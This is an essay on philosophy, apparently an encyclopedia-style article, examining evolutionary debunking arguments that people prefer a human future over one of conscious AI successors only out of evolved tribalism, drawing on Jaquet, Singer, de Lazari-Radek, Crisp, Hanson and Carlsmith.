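# Evolutionary debunking arguments against valuing human survival

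## What it means to value human survival, and how a debunking argument works

According to an evolutionary debunking argument against valuing human survival, people want humanity to continue, rather than give way to artificial intelligence (AI), only because evolution gave them a bias towards their own group, so the preference lacks justification. Philosophers had already used arguments of this form against other moral beliefs, such as the beliefs that people have stronger reasons to help their own children than to help strangers and that humans matter more than other animals. In the AI version, they apply the same reasoning to whether it would matter if AI systems replaced humanity.

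An AI successor is an AI system, or a population of them, that takes humanity's place. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for suitable AI to replace humanity. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), this idea has gained momentum in recent years.

Consider two futures, both a thousand years away, when everyone alive today has died of ordinary causes. In one, ten billion humans live on Earth. In the other, people gradually stopped having children, without being forced to, and ten billion AI successors live there instead. The successors are conscious. They have friendships and quarrels, do science, and enjoy their lives exactly as much as the humans enjoy theirs. Is the human future better?

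Most people would probably prefer humans even to successors that seemed just like them, though the evidence is indirect. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, interviewed people about imagined robots that were indistinguishable from humans, and most participants still preferred the humans. Many ended up saying that being a living organism has value in itself. But participants also thought the robots would lack consciousness, a soul or empathy, so some had not really accepted the premise. Anyone who thinks the robots would feel nothing has a reason other than group bias to prefer humans. When a later experiment described the robots as capable of consciousness, people became more comfortable with them but still worried about human distinctiveness.

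The writer Matthew Barnett suggests in *A reflection on the posts I have written* that making the preservation of the human species the chief goal of AI policy is "likely rooted in a bias" that automatically favours humans over artificial entities. The philosopher François Jaquet gives an evolutionary account of such a bias in *Speciesism and Tribalism* (2021). He argues that the belief that humans matter more than other animals comes largely from tribalism, the evolved tendency to favour members of one's own group over outsiders. Jaquet was writing about animals, but AI successors would also be outsiders, and critics of the preference for human survival think the same tendency shapes how we see them.

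### Four things people may mean

"Valuing human survival" covers at least four attitudes, and a person can hold some of them without the others.

The least controversial is wanting the people now alive not to die. The two futures leave this out on purpose, but it is hard to keep out of more realistic stories. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. Alexander bets that even people relaxed about AI succession would side with humanity, because the aliens would be violating basic rights to life, liberty and property. Someone can accept that explanation and have no opinion on whether a human future is better than an alien one.

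*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) separates wanting the species to continue from concern about deaths. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. They then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. Someone counting deaths should pick the first, and someone thinking of the species' lost future should pick the second. Among British participants who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% picked the second. When the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them, the figure was 47%. An American sample showed a smaller rise, from 19% to 29%, which just missed statistical significance. It seems that a fair number of people care about the species as such, but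 think less about its survival when a catastrophe also kills people.

Barnett calls this attitude "human species preservationism" in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) and illustrates it with an example. Suppose that delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years would lower the probability of human extinction by one percentage point, but billions of people who might have lived would die. A species preservationist would find the delay acceptable, while someone who cared mainly about people alive today would not.

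People may also count human interests above the like interests of others, which is speciesism. Jaquet gives the example of a cat, Kate, who would benefit from a nap exactly as much as a human, Hugh, would benefit from a bath. A speciesist gives Hugh's bath more weight. People often use the word as an accusation (Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a speciesist at a birthday party in 2015), but Jaquet defines it descriptively, as giving more or less weight to like interests according to species. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, also defines speciesism without assuming it is wrong, since that is what the two sides dispute.

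Speciesists reject the principle, which Hopster takes from the philosopher Peter Singer, that like interests deserve equal weight. The principle does not require equal treatment. A starving dog and a starving child need different food, but it would violate the principle to discount the dog's hunger because it is a dog's. This distinction matters for interpreting a poll by the research firm Public First, in which only 30% of respondents thought an AI deserved equal treatment even if it could feel on the same level as a human. The result hints at speciesism towards AI, but a respondent could refuse equal treatment and still give like interests equal weight.

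Finally, a person may prefer a human future to an AI one. Comparing the two futures isolates this preference, which is the main target of the debunking argument.

This attitude differs from wanting the species to continue, though the two are easily confused. A person who wants only the latter could be content with a modest human population in a civilisation made up mostly of AI systems. Surveys about extinction do not show which attitude people have, because they usually compare humanity with nothing at all. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that between 66% and 70% of participants in three samples, two American and one Chinese, thought extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. On average, participants considered it bad even without suffering. One of the reasons they endorsed most strongly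 was the loss of all human progress, but AI successors might continue that progress. As Barnett points out, an asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, whereas AI systems that replaced humanity would probably build one.

The preference is also not quite speciesism. The humans of one future never meet the successors of the other, so nobody has to weigh a human's pain against a successor's. A person could give every pain its full weight and still think that something is lost when the last human dies, perhaps a history or a way of living. Barnett gives this difference little weight and counts species preservationism as speciesist because it excludes, even in principle, an AI civilisation of equal value. That may be right about many people who hold the view, but Jaquet's argument is about how people weigh interests, and the critic has to show that it also applies to how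 they rank futures.

The critic stipulates that the successors are conscious to see whether any preference for humans remains once that difference is removed. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) defines sentientism, a common view in ethics, as the view that an entity matters morally for its own sake if and only if it is sentient, that is, capable of experiences that feel good or bad to it. On that view, a world of unfeeling machines contains nobody whose life could go well, so a strictly impartial observer would prefer the humans. Alexander also says that the erasure of consciousness from the universe would be a loss, "maybe a total loss".

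Nobody knows whether real AI systems would meet the condition. Barnett thinks sophisticated ones probably would, because consciousness seems to have evolved more than once and, in most theories of it, little depends on anything unique to biology. Others are much less sure, and their doubt is a practical reason to prefer humans that the debunking argument does not address.

### Pam and the kangaroo

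Jaquet explains debunking arguments with a story. Pam comes home after a night out, sees a kangaroo sitting at her kitchen table, and believes that a marsupial has broken into her house. Then she remembers that she has eaten hallucinogenic mushrooms of a kind that makes people see marsupials.

The argument against Pam's belief has two premises. The causal premise is that her belief results from a visual experience under the influence of the drug. The epistemic premise is that such experiences are a poor guide to what is in one's kitchen. Together they lead to the conclusion that her belief is unjustified. Hopster, drawing on the philosopher Guy Kahane, gives the moral version the same structure. Its causal premise is that some process explains a moral intuition, and its epistemic premise is that this process is "off-track", meaning that it does not track whether the intuition is true. The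 conclusion is that the intuition is unjustified.

The conclusion is that Pam's belief is unjustified, not that it is false, because there might still be a kangaroo in the kitchen. What she has learned removes her reason for believing there is one but gives her no reason to believe there isn't. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief false. Pam would have one if her house had a perfectly reliable burglar alarm that had stayed silent all night.

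An off-track process can sometimes produce a true belief. During the 2010 football World Cup, people formed beliefs about upcoming matches from the predictions of an octopus named Paul. Jaquet grants that these beliefs were true but calls their basis defective, because the octopus's choices had no connection to the results. A process is also suspect if it often produces false beliefs, as horoscopes and wishful thinking do. Jaquet makes both criticisms of tribalism, arguing that it evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth and has produced many false beliefs, especially racist ones.

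However, showing that a belief might have had a bad cause is not enough to debunk it. In *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Cosker-Rowland (2019) discusses jurors who have eyewitnesses, fingerprints and DNA evidence against a defendant. A vast conspiracy could have planted all of it, in which case the jurors would believe the defendant was guilty even if he were innocent. Their belief is still justified, because they have no good reason to think there was a conspiracy. Cosker-Rowland therefore requires good reason to believe that the suspect process occurred and caused the belief, and reason to think it would have caused the belief even if the belief were false. A plausible story about ancestral tribes would not establish the causal premise without evidence that tribal psychology produces the judgement in question.

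Debunking can also be partial. Suppose someone is 90% confident that humans matter more than other animals, and that tribalism supplies 30 of those percentage points. Jaquet proposes subtracting whatever defective processes contribute, which would leave a justified confidence of at most 60%. This arithmetic is rough, because if tribalism supplied all 90 points, the subtraction would leave zero confidence, which amounts to certainty that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater cannot justify that certainty. It seems better to say that confidence should fall to the level the person's remaining evidence supports.

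### The argument in full

Global debunking arguments target all moral beliefs, while local ones target only some. The argument against valuing human survival is local, and has to be, because a global argument would also discredit the belief that AI successors count for as much as humans do. Cosker-Rowland notes that a local argument therefore needs both a debunking claim and a "vindicatory" claim that some moral beliefs do not have the same sort of off-track origin.

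The critic here wants to discredit a form of partiality, which is giving more weight to some individuals because of their relation to oneself, without discrediting impartial concern for everyone's welfare. Partiality usually goes together with speciesism, but a Martian who ranked humans above every other species would be speciesist without being partial. A human who favours humans because they are "us" is both. Tribalism could explain the human's attitude but not the Martian's.

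This form of argument needs one adjustment to apply to a preference, because a preference, unlike Pam's belief, can't be true or false. The argument can instead attack the judgement that normally goes with the preference, that the human future is the better one. A critic has less to argue against when someone merely wants humans to carry on and makes no claim about which future is better.

The debunking argument is not a reason to favor the AI future, because an undercutting defeater by itself only removes support for a belief.

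1. Most people judge that a human future is better than a future of conscious AI successors with equal welfare.
2. They judge this because of an evolved tendency to favour their own group. (This is the causal premise.)
3. That tendency is an off-track process: it would lead people to rank their own group's future higher whether or not it was better. (This is the epistemic premise.)
4. People have no independent support for the judgement that would be enough to justify it.
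5. Therefore the judgement is unjustified.
6. The principle that like interests count equally, whoever has them, does not owe its appeal to group bias or to any other off-track process. (This is the vindicatory premise.)
7. Therefore people who compare the two futures should rely on the impartial principle, and have no justified ground for ranking the human one higher.

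## The evolutionary case against partiality to self, family and group

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick ended *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) with a conflict he could not resolve. He thought that careful reflection equally supported egoism, the principle that a person's only reason to do anything is to promote their own good, and universal benevolence, the principle that, viewed impartially, anyone's good counts as much as anyone else's. His utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, rests on universal benevolence.

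Egoism and universal benevolence often recommend the same conduct, but not always. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, you are shipwrecked and can save either your own life or that of a stranger who would live longer. Egoism favours saving yourself, and universal benevolence favours saving the stranger. Sidgwick found no ground for ranking one principle above the other, so he concluded that either choice would be rational. He called this the dualism of practical reason, and it made him despair of finding a rational basis for deciding what people ought to do.

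Parfit and Roger Crisp have proposed a milder view, on which both principles supply reasons and sometimes one outweighs the other. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued more boldly that evolution explains away the appeal of egoism, and of partiality in general, but not the appeal of universal benevolence. The argument against valuing human survival has the same structure, in that a partial judgement conflicts with an impartial principle and the critic uses evolution to decide between them.

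### How natural selection could produce partiality

The standard explanation of partiality to family is kin selection. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread even if helping leaves the animal with fewer offspring, because the relatives may carry copies of the same gene. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the condition in the 1960s:

rB > C

C is the number of expected offspring the helper loses, B is the number the relatives gain, and r is relatedness. The value of r is 1/2 for a child or full sibling and 1/8 for a first cousin.

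The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would not die for his brother but would die for two brothers or eight cousins. As Singer and de Lazari-Radek point out in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), those numbers are the break-even point. Suppose everyone involved could otherwise expect the same number of children, and count that number as 1. If a man dies to save eight cousins, the benefit weighted by relatedness (rB) is 8 × 1/8 = 1, which only equals the cost. If he saves nine, rB is 9/8, and a gene for making such sacrifices would spread. Someone following the rule "propagate your genes" would therefore have to die only to save at least three brothers or nine cousins.

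If kin selection shaped human behaviour, it did so through feelings such as parental love, since people do not calculate relatedness before jumping into a river to save someone. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that a man loves his children more than his nephews, his nephews more than his cousins and his cousins more than strangers, and that his sense of duty follows the same order. Singer, in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), credits Hume with describing this pattern correctly but says only evolutionary theory explains it.

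Partiality to friends probably has a different source, reciprocal altruism. One monkey picks parasites off another, and later they swap roles. Both benefit as long as each gains more from being helped than it loses by helping, and cheats do not gain an advantage. Animals therefore have to recognise cheats and refuse to help them again, which requires some intelligence and a small, stable group. Singer thinks much of human morality could have grown from this. A preference for partners who return favours could develop into friendship and loyalty, and once animals can also resent those who don't, and talk about them, they could develop ideas of fairness and deserved punishment.

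Selection could also have favoured some loyalty to a group. Small, isolated breeding groups compete with one another and die out fairly often, so a readiness to make sacrifices for the group might sometimes spread, especially where the group rewards heroes and punishes shirkers. Singer says selection among individuals would still push towards self-interest, but less effectively. He does not expect loyalty to the species to evolve in a similar way, because species replace one another too slowly and too rarely for selection between them to matter much. He concludes that caring about others simply because they are human brings no evolutionary advantage. If that is right, a critic cannot explain a preference for humanity in the same way as a parent's preference for a child.

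### Singer's attack on common intuitions

In 2005, Singer criticized the practice of testing moral theories against our intuitions about particular cases. Opponents of utilitarianism often argue this way. One of them imagined a sheriff who could prevent a mob from lynching half a dozen innocent people by framing one innocent man. Utilitarianism seems to tell the sheriff to frame him, but most people feel that this would be wrong, and opponents conclude that utilitarianism is false. John Rawls developed such reasoning into a method he called reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our principles and considered judgements until they fit each other. Singer objected that this method treats moral intuitions as data. If some intuitions are left over from the conditions in which our ancestors evolved, contradicting them may not count against a theory.

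He drew on two bodies of psychological research. Jonathan Haidt had told people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately called it wrong. They offered reasons, such as inbreeding or emotional harm, that the story had already excluded, and kept their verdict even when they ran out of reasons. Joshua Greene had scanned people's brains while they considered dilemmas about runaway trolleys. Most people would divert a trolley that is about to kill five people onto a track where it will kill one, but would not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it, although both acts kill one person to save five. Greene found that cases like the footbridge produced more activity in areas of the brain associated with emotion. The few people who approved of pushing took longer to answer and showed more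 activity in areas associated with reasoning.

Singer proposed that our ancestors could kill one another only at close quarters, by hitting, strangling or pushing, and evolved a strong emotional aversion to doing so. We have no such aversion to killing by throwing a railway switch, because nobody could kill that way until a century or two ago. He thought it made no moral difference whether a way of killing existed a million years ago, and concluded that philosophers should stop looking for a principle to justify judging the two cases differently.

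Critics can reply that utilitarians need intuitions too, such as the intuition that five deaths are worse than one. Singer answered that this intuition doesn't look like a product of evolution, since selection gave people no general love of mankind. He suggested that it is a rational intuition, closer to Sidgwick's self-evident principles than to a gut reaction.

The brain scans support this only weakly, so the argument has to rest mainly on the evolutionary claim. Singer himself called the scans preliminary and said they could not prove any moral view right or wrong. They also compare snap reactions with second thoughts, whereas many opponents of utilitarianism have thought about these cases for decades. Crisp (2016), in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, was willing to bet that philosophers such as Judith Jarvis Thomson and Frances Kamm, who defend non-utilitarian principles, would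 show the same brain activity as Singer and Greene when stating their fundamental principles.

### Three conditions for trusting an intuition

The 2012 paper develops that claim, starting from a global debunking argument by the philosopher Sharon Street. Street argues that evolution shaped people's values by favouring those that helped them survive and reproduce. In her view, anyone who believes in objective moral truths must then either accept that our values match those truths by remarkable coincidence or claim that grasping them helped our ancestors reproduce, which she considers poor science.

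De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept this for much of everyday morality but exempt universal benevolence. They find the same exemption in Sidgwick. Darwin had suggested that if people lived like hive bees, mothers would think it their duty to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick replied that this might cast doubt on particular moral rules, but not on a principle as abstract as universal benevolence, which allows rules to vary with circumstances.

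They give three conditions for thinking an intuition highly reliable. It should come from careful reflection, other careful thinkers should agree with it, and there should be no plausible explanation of it as the product of evolution or another process that doesn't track the truth.

On their view, partiality fails the condition about origins. Creatures that looked after themselves and their relatives would have left more descendants, so people would have come to feel that their own and their family's good matters more, whether or not it does. Universal benevolence seems to meet the condition. Someone who spends food or effort on distant strangers, with no prospect of return, will usually leave fewer descendants, so evolution should have worked against the principle, yet people believe it.

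This leaves unexplained how anyone came to believe that one person's good matters no more than another's. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that the ability to reason "comes as a package". Our ancestors needed reason to solve practical problems, and natural selection could not supply the useful parts without the rest. The ability to do advanced physics and mathematics was part of the package, though it did not help our ancestors survive. They suggest that the ability to see that everyone's good matters equally was part of it too.

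A 2015 blog post, *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, objects to this last step. If universal benevolence is a by-product of reason, that already explains why people believe in it, so its truth isn't needed to explain the belief. The package theory shows how people could have acquired a capacity to grasp moral truths, but not that they did. This objection seems right, though the comparison with mathematics weakens it slightly, because a general ability that gets simple sums right might be expected to get harder ones right too. But people can check simple sums against the world, by counting the food that is left, and they have no such check for a moral principle.

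The condition about agreement is also in doubt. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that leading thinkers in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Hinduism and Buddhism arrived at something like universal benevolence. Crisp replies that these traditions' teachings are mostly tied to roles and reciprocity, and are far from counting everyone's good equally. If the Golden Rule is close enough to universal benevolence to count as agreement, an egoist could point out that the same traditions usually allow or require some self-love.

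Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, notes that meeting the three conditions gives grounds for thinking an intuition reliable, but that failing one, such as the condition about origins, does not automatically make it unreliable. To debunk partiality, de Lazari-Radek and Singer need the stronger claim that an intuition loses its support if it came from a process that does not track truth. Kahane's main objection is that this claim would also discredit the belief that pain is bad. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that either egoism and utilitarianism are both debunked or neither is. In their 2016 reply to critics, Singer and de Lazari-Radek described their own argument as "persuasive but not decisive".

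### A parent, a child and two strangers

Suppose a mother can save either her own daughter from drowning or two children she has never met. Most people would probably say that she is entitled to save her daughter, and many would think less of her if she didn't. But universal benevolence seems to favour saving the two strangers.

The causal premise looks strong here. The daughter's relatedness to her mother is 1/2 and the strangers' is roughly zero, so kin selection would favour a mother who felt that she must save her daughter. But this explanation doesn't perfectly fit people's judgments. By the same arithmetic, the mother should feel equally sure with two thousand strangers in the water, and many people who side with her against two would hesitate at two thousand. They would also probably give an adoptive mother the same permission, although she shares no more genes with her child than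 with the strangers. A debunker can answer that selection works through feelings, which respond to having raised a child rather than to genetic relatedness itself, and that people hesitate at two thousand because impartial reasoning counteracts those feelings. Both answers are plausible, but kin selection still explains the strength of the mother's feeling better than it explains exactly what people think she may do.

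The philosopher Brad Hooker offered another example of a poor fit. Most people think that, other things being equal, one should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative rather than a small benefit to a young, fertile one, even though this is a poor way to spread one's genes. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that universal benevolence already implies this, because it favours the larger benefit whoever receives it. To defend partiality, Hooker would need a case in which one should favour a relative over a stranger who would gain even more. They offer a second explanation for that judgement, which is that people learn morality from their parents and elders, who benefit when the young put family first.

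Explanations like this are easy to come up with but hard to test. Kahane observes that philosophers' opinions about which moral beliefs evolution can explain tend to match suspiciously well with the moral views they already held.

Even if kin selection produced the judgement about the mother, that origin may not discredit it. Crisp compares the judgement with arithmetic. Our ancestors may have learned to add because they had to share out food, but nobody doubts that 7 + 5 = 12 for that reason. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that selection favoured adding correctly, because a hunter who added wrongly would have gone short of food. A mother who was mistaken about her duties would have suffered no similar loss, as long as she looked after her children.

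Even if this reply works, it does not show that the mother acted wrongly, because an evolved origin is an undercutting defeater. De Lazari-Radek and Singer allow that parents may have stronger obligations to their own children, but say that the justification cannot start from how strongly people feel those obligations. Anyone who accepts universal benevolence can instead argue that children do better when particular adults take responsibility for them, and that a child usually depends on its own parents more than on anyone else. Sidgwick's wording leaves room for this argument, because he denied it was self-evident that people owe more to their own children than to others "whose happiness equally depends on our exertions". In the water, though, all three children depend equally on the mother, so the argument does not cover the rescue.

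A utilitarian can still appeal to another of Sidgwick's distinctions, between whether an act is best and whether it is useful to blame someone for it. Parents who love their children enough to save them first probably do a great deal of good over a lifetime, and blaming them for it would do harm. On this account, the mother did the worse thing, but nobody should blame her.

Crisp calls Sidgwick's denial "somewhat remarkable" and suspects that the vast majority of rational people would reject such extreme impartiality. Singer and de Lazari-Radek generally reply to such appeals that their opponents are relying on the very intuitions under suspicion. Crisp answers that if the belief about one's own children needs more support than a strong sense that it is true, so does universal benevolence, which Sidgwick accepted because it seemed self-evident to him.

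### Is egoism the wrong target?

The case of the mother concerns partiality to family, but de Lazari-Radek and Singer's target is egoism, and several critics think that evolution does little to help them refute it. According to egoism, people have reason to promote only their own good. Crisp points out that egoists would have no motive to go through childbirth and child-rearing, and that a population of them might have fought itself to extinction. Evolution should instead produce kin altruism, a concern for oneself and one's relatives that is broader than egoism and narrower than universal benevolence. Kahane adds that egoists would have reproduced poorly in the small, close-knit communities of our ancestors, so evolution, if anything, explains why most people reject egoism. Universal benevolence itself implies the weaker belief that people have some reason to pursue their own good.

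Singer and de Lazari-Radek concede that evolution would not select for egoism, but they argue that egoism is closer than universal benevolence to what it would select for. Staying alive and well usually helps a person to have children and look after relatives, whereas sacrifices for strangers usually don't. They expect evolution to have produced concern for oneself, kin, partners in cooperation and members of a face-to-face group of at most about 200 people, but not for anyone else.

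This answers only part of the objection. It explains why people care a great deal about themselves, but egoism is the further claim that nothing else gives them a reason to act. Natural selection does not seem to explain why Sidgwick found that claim plausible. It explains partiality to one's family or group much better. The objection therefore does little to defend a preference for a human future, because that preference is a partiality towards a group.

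Crisp returned to the question in a 2025 article that reuses the title *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. He once defended something like Sidgwick's dualism, but now doubts that self-interest is a rational basis for action in its own right. He still thinks evolution favours kin altruism rather than egoism, and that even kin altruism can resist debunking. He changed his mind mainly because of a contrast between value and identity.

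Crisp now finds it undeniable that there is some reason to produce more happiness, though other reasons may outweigh it. If two acts involve the same injustice and differ only in how much happiness they produce, he thinks any reasonable person would see some reason to choose the one that produces more. He is much less sure that he has a reason to favour himself when two outcomes differ only in whether he or an innocent stranger does better. He imagines visiting two planets, one where rational beings throw away value for no reason and another where they willingly sacrifice their own good for others and attach no importance to who benefits. The rationality of the wasteful beings seems to him more open to doubt.

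Crisp also thinks that egoism depends on a self that lasts through time. If there are only moments of consciousness, as some Buddhists hold, it is hard to say whose good an egoist should promote, but it could still be better for the world to contain more well-being. Crisp does not conclude, however, that universal benevolence is correct. Equally well-informed philosophers continue to disagree, and he thinks they should suspend judgement and study how moral beliefs arise.

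In this reassessment, evolution no longer favors one side, since Crisp says that it made people both somewhat selfish and somewhat benevolent. Preferring a human future to an AI one because it is "ours" rests on identity, which Crisp trusts less. But the two futures contain equal welfare, so someone who prefers the human one is not like the beings who throw value away, and the principle Crisp finds undeniable does not determine which future to choose.

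### Giving up species but keeping family

Many people would happily give up the idea that species matters, but not the idea that their children have a special claim on them. Jaquet considers this combination in a footnote to his argument that tribalism produces speciesism. He addresses the worry that tribalism may also underlie the belief that people owe more to their friends and family than to strangers. If that belief is true, tribalism looks less like a source of error.

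Jaquet gives two answers. First, he argues that the belief that we have duties to family and friends does not come from tribalism. Tribalism's function is to help people cooperate in large groups of strangers, whereas the belief in duties to family probably comes from kin altruism and the belief in duties to friends from reciprocal altruism. Second, he argues that we should not assume these beliefs are justified. Kin altruism and reciprocal altruism also evolved, and the beliefs they produce may be unjustified, a possibility for which Jaquet cites de Lazari-Radek and Singer.

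Someone who wants to defend partiality to family but reject partiality to the species can accept the point about separate sources but has to resist the point about evolution. If the complaint against tribalism is just that it evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth, the same complaint applies equally to parental love. Jaquet's other complaint, that tribalism has a record of producing false beliefs such as racist ones, applies less to parental love. Parental love can also mislead people, for example when they hire their own children over better candidates, but it has nothing like the same record.

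A better justification for family partiality would not depend on the feeling of partiality. One candidate is the relationship itself. A mother has cared for her daughter for years, made promises to her and taught her to rely on her. Nobody alive today has that kind of relationship with people who will live in a thousand years, whether they are human or not. If a shared history is what justifies partiality, it justifies a good deal of partiality to one's children and very little to distant members of one's species.

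Kin selection and reciprocity plausibly explain love of family and friends, but neither would directly make anyone care whether humans or AI successors live on Earth in a thousand years. Relatedness along a single line of descent halves with every generation, so it falls below one in eight billion after 33 generations, or about a thousand years. People that far in the future also cannot return favours. A critic who traces a preference for humans over AI successors to evolution therefore has to rely on tribalism.

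## The charge that favouring humans over AI successors is evolved tribalism

Jaquet's 2021 paper on animals contains the most complete argument that tribalism explains why people put humans first. People who defend speciesism mostly appeal to the intuition that humans matter more, which the American judge Richard Posner called "deeper than any reason that could be given for it". To their opponents, it seems wrong to ignore the interests of intelligent, peaceful aliens, and odd for anyone's moral importance to depend on a merely biological feature. Jaquet hoped that asking where the intuition about humans comes from would help to resolve this stalemate.

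### Jaquet's argument about animals

Perhaps people favour humans only because humans have more sophisticated minds. Jaquet replies that some humans have mental disabilities so severe that their abilities don't exceed those of many animals, and hardly anyone would be willing to farm and eat them. It therefore seems to be species that people care about. His argument against the belief that humans matter more has two premises:

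1. Tribalism largely shapes the belief that humans' interests matter more than the like interests of other animals. (This is the causal premise.)
2. Tribalism is a defective source of moral beliefs. (This is the epistemic premise.)
3. Therefore the belief is unjustified, at least to the extent that it depends on tribalism.

Following the philosopher Édouard Machery, Jaquet describes tribalism as a three-step process. People first notice which groups matter around them. They then sort individuals into insiders and outsiders by markers such as language, skin colour or clothing. Finally, they reason about the groups. They assume that members of a group share some deep nature, deny outsiders some of the capacities they consider typically human, treat outsiders worse, and come to believe that outsiders' interests deserve less weight. The debunking argument depends on that last belief, because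 a habit of treating outsiders badly would not by itself give a debunker a belief to call unjustified.

Jaquet thinks people go through the same steps with animals. The division between humans and animals is one of the first that children learn, and people can tell at a glance which side a creature is on. They then deny that animals have complex thoughts and emotions, and give their interests less weight. He traces this tendency to the tens of thousands of years when humans lived in tribes of a few thousand, where it helped to recognise and trust members they had never met.

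An argument of this kind only undercuts speciesism, but Jaquet still concludes that speciesism is wrong. He reasons that ethics is largely a matter of reconciling conflicting intuitions, so discrediting one strengthens the case for its rivals. Once the intuition about humans is discredited, the intuitions about peaceful aliens and biological features remain. A critic of the preference for a human future would need similar intuitions to conclude that the preference is wrong.

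The critic also can't use Jaquet's other explanation of speciesism. In earlier work he argued that people who love animals but eat them feel uncomfortable about it, and relieve the discomfort by deciding that animals' interests don't matter much. This explanation is compatible with the tribalism one, and he thinks that together they account for a large part of people's confidence in speciesism. But nobody eats AI successors or can have mistreated them yet, so the critic has to rely on tribalism alone to explain why people favour humans over them.

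### Robin Hanson's version for AI

The economist Robin Hanson has come closest to making this argument about AI. In 2023 he recorded about a dozen conversations on AI risk with people of widely differing views. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he wrote that the best single explanation of their disagreement was how much each person "others" the AIs, meaning how strongly they see humans as "us" and AIs as "them".

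Hanson thinks natural selection made people loyal to particular groups, those whose members left more descendants by favouring one another. In his view, human minds then overgeneralised this loyalty into a rule of siding with one's own group more strongly the more different its rivals feel. AIs feel about as different as anything could, so the rule makes people favour humans very strongly. But the selection that produced the original loyalty has no bearing on a civilisation expanding into new kinds of mind, and Hanson concludes it would be "a mistake to embrace these anti-AI intuitions".

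Hanson's account fits Jaquet's three steps fairly well. Any debate about AI risk makes the division between humans and AIs salient, just as, in Jaquet's view, debates about speciesism make species salient and so may strengthen participants' bias. The sorting step is less straightforward. People can recognise a robot by its body, but Hanson pointed out in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) that they mostly could not tell whether they were exchanging messages with one of the best AIs or with a person. On the third step, Hanson found that the people most partial to humans tended to believe in a fixed human core, expect AIs to be selfish and deceptive, and value AIs' experiences less.

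Hanson's evidence for the bias is that these opinions go together, which he thinks would otherwise be puzzling. The combination isn't very puzzling, because someone who believes that a mind's values depend heavily on how it came about would expect humans to stay recognisably human and AIs to turn out strange, and would worry about AIs for that reason. Hanson accepts that othering can result from seeing differences as well as cause it. He also relied on his impression of a few conversations, mostly with people who had thought about AI for years and might not resemble the public.

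The third step faces a further difficulty, which is that people who deny that an AI feels anything may be right. Bias is a good explanation when people deny that a foreign nation feels grief, because they are wrong. A reader suggested to Hanson that many of the people he had talked to thought of AIs as things with no values at all, like a factory that goes on building cars after everyone has died, rather than as beings with different values. That opinion could come from tribalism or from an ordinary judgement about machines.

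Jaquet objects to the bias because evolution is no guide to moral truth, whereas Hanson argues in *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* that fear of AIs is a mistake even by evolution's own standard. Hanson regards AIs as our descendants because they will inherit human humour, love, law and much else, and he argues that natural selection strongly favours creatures that favour their descendants, including descendants very unlike themselves. But few of our ancestors could do anything for descendants beyond their great-grandchildren, and until recently none could have descendants without DNA, so no general habit of favouring distant descendants evolved. Our general wariness of strange creatures therefore "misfires" when we think about AIs.

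The point about descendants is a weak addition to the argument. An AI carries none of its makers' genes, so relatedness (r) in Hamilton's formula is zero, and genetic selection would not favour sacrifices for its sake. Hanson needs cultural inheritance to count as well. Even if it does, a critic who denies that evolution is a guide to whom we should value can't then cite what evolution would have favoured. Hanson anticipates the reply that people care about what is right, not what evolution favours, and answers that few moral thinkers would give priority to a raw fear of "the other". That answer doesn't rely on the point about descendants. Another reader observed that people also evolved to fear predators, parasites and enemy warriors, and that fearing AIs would be correct if they behaved like those.

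Hanson mainly targets fear of what AIs will do, so his argument depends on a factual claim about how dangerous they are. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in three steps. First, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or seize power, and more likely to create a future with almost no value. Second, these beliefs are false. Third, the extra fear is therefore best understood as arbitrary partiality to one's own group. Carlsmith says the real dispute is over the second step, and he seems to be right, since if AIs are more dangerous, that alone would explain the extra fear. In the two futures described at the start, the successors are peaceful and live well by stipulation, so this dispute doesn't arise. If people still prefer the humans, danger can't justify that preference,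 and tribalism becomes a more plausible explanation.

### Successionists who do not appeal to evolution

Most people who would welcome AI successors rely on other arguments. The essay *Alignment and succession* (2026), from the blog No Set Gauge, distinguishes two views they may hold: "control successionism", that AIs should steer the future instead of humans, and "experiential successionism", that a world in which only AIs had experiences could be at least as good as a human one. A person could want AIs to govern a world full of humans, so the preference for a human future conflicts mainly with experiential successionism.

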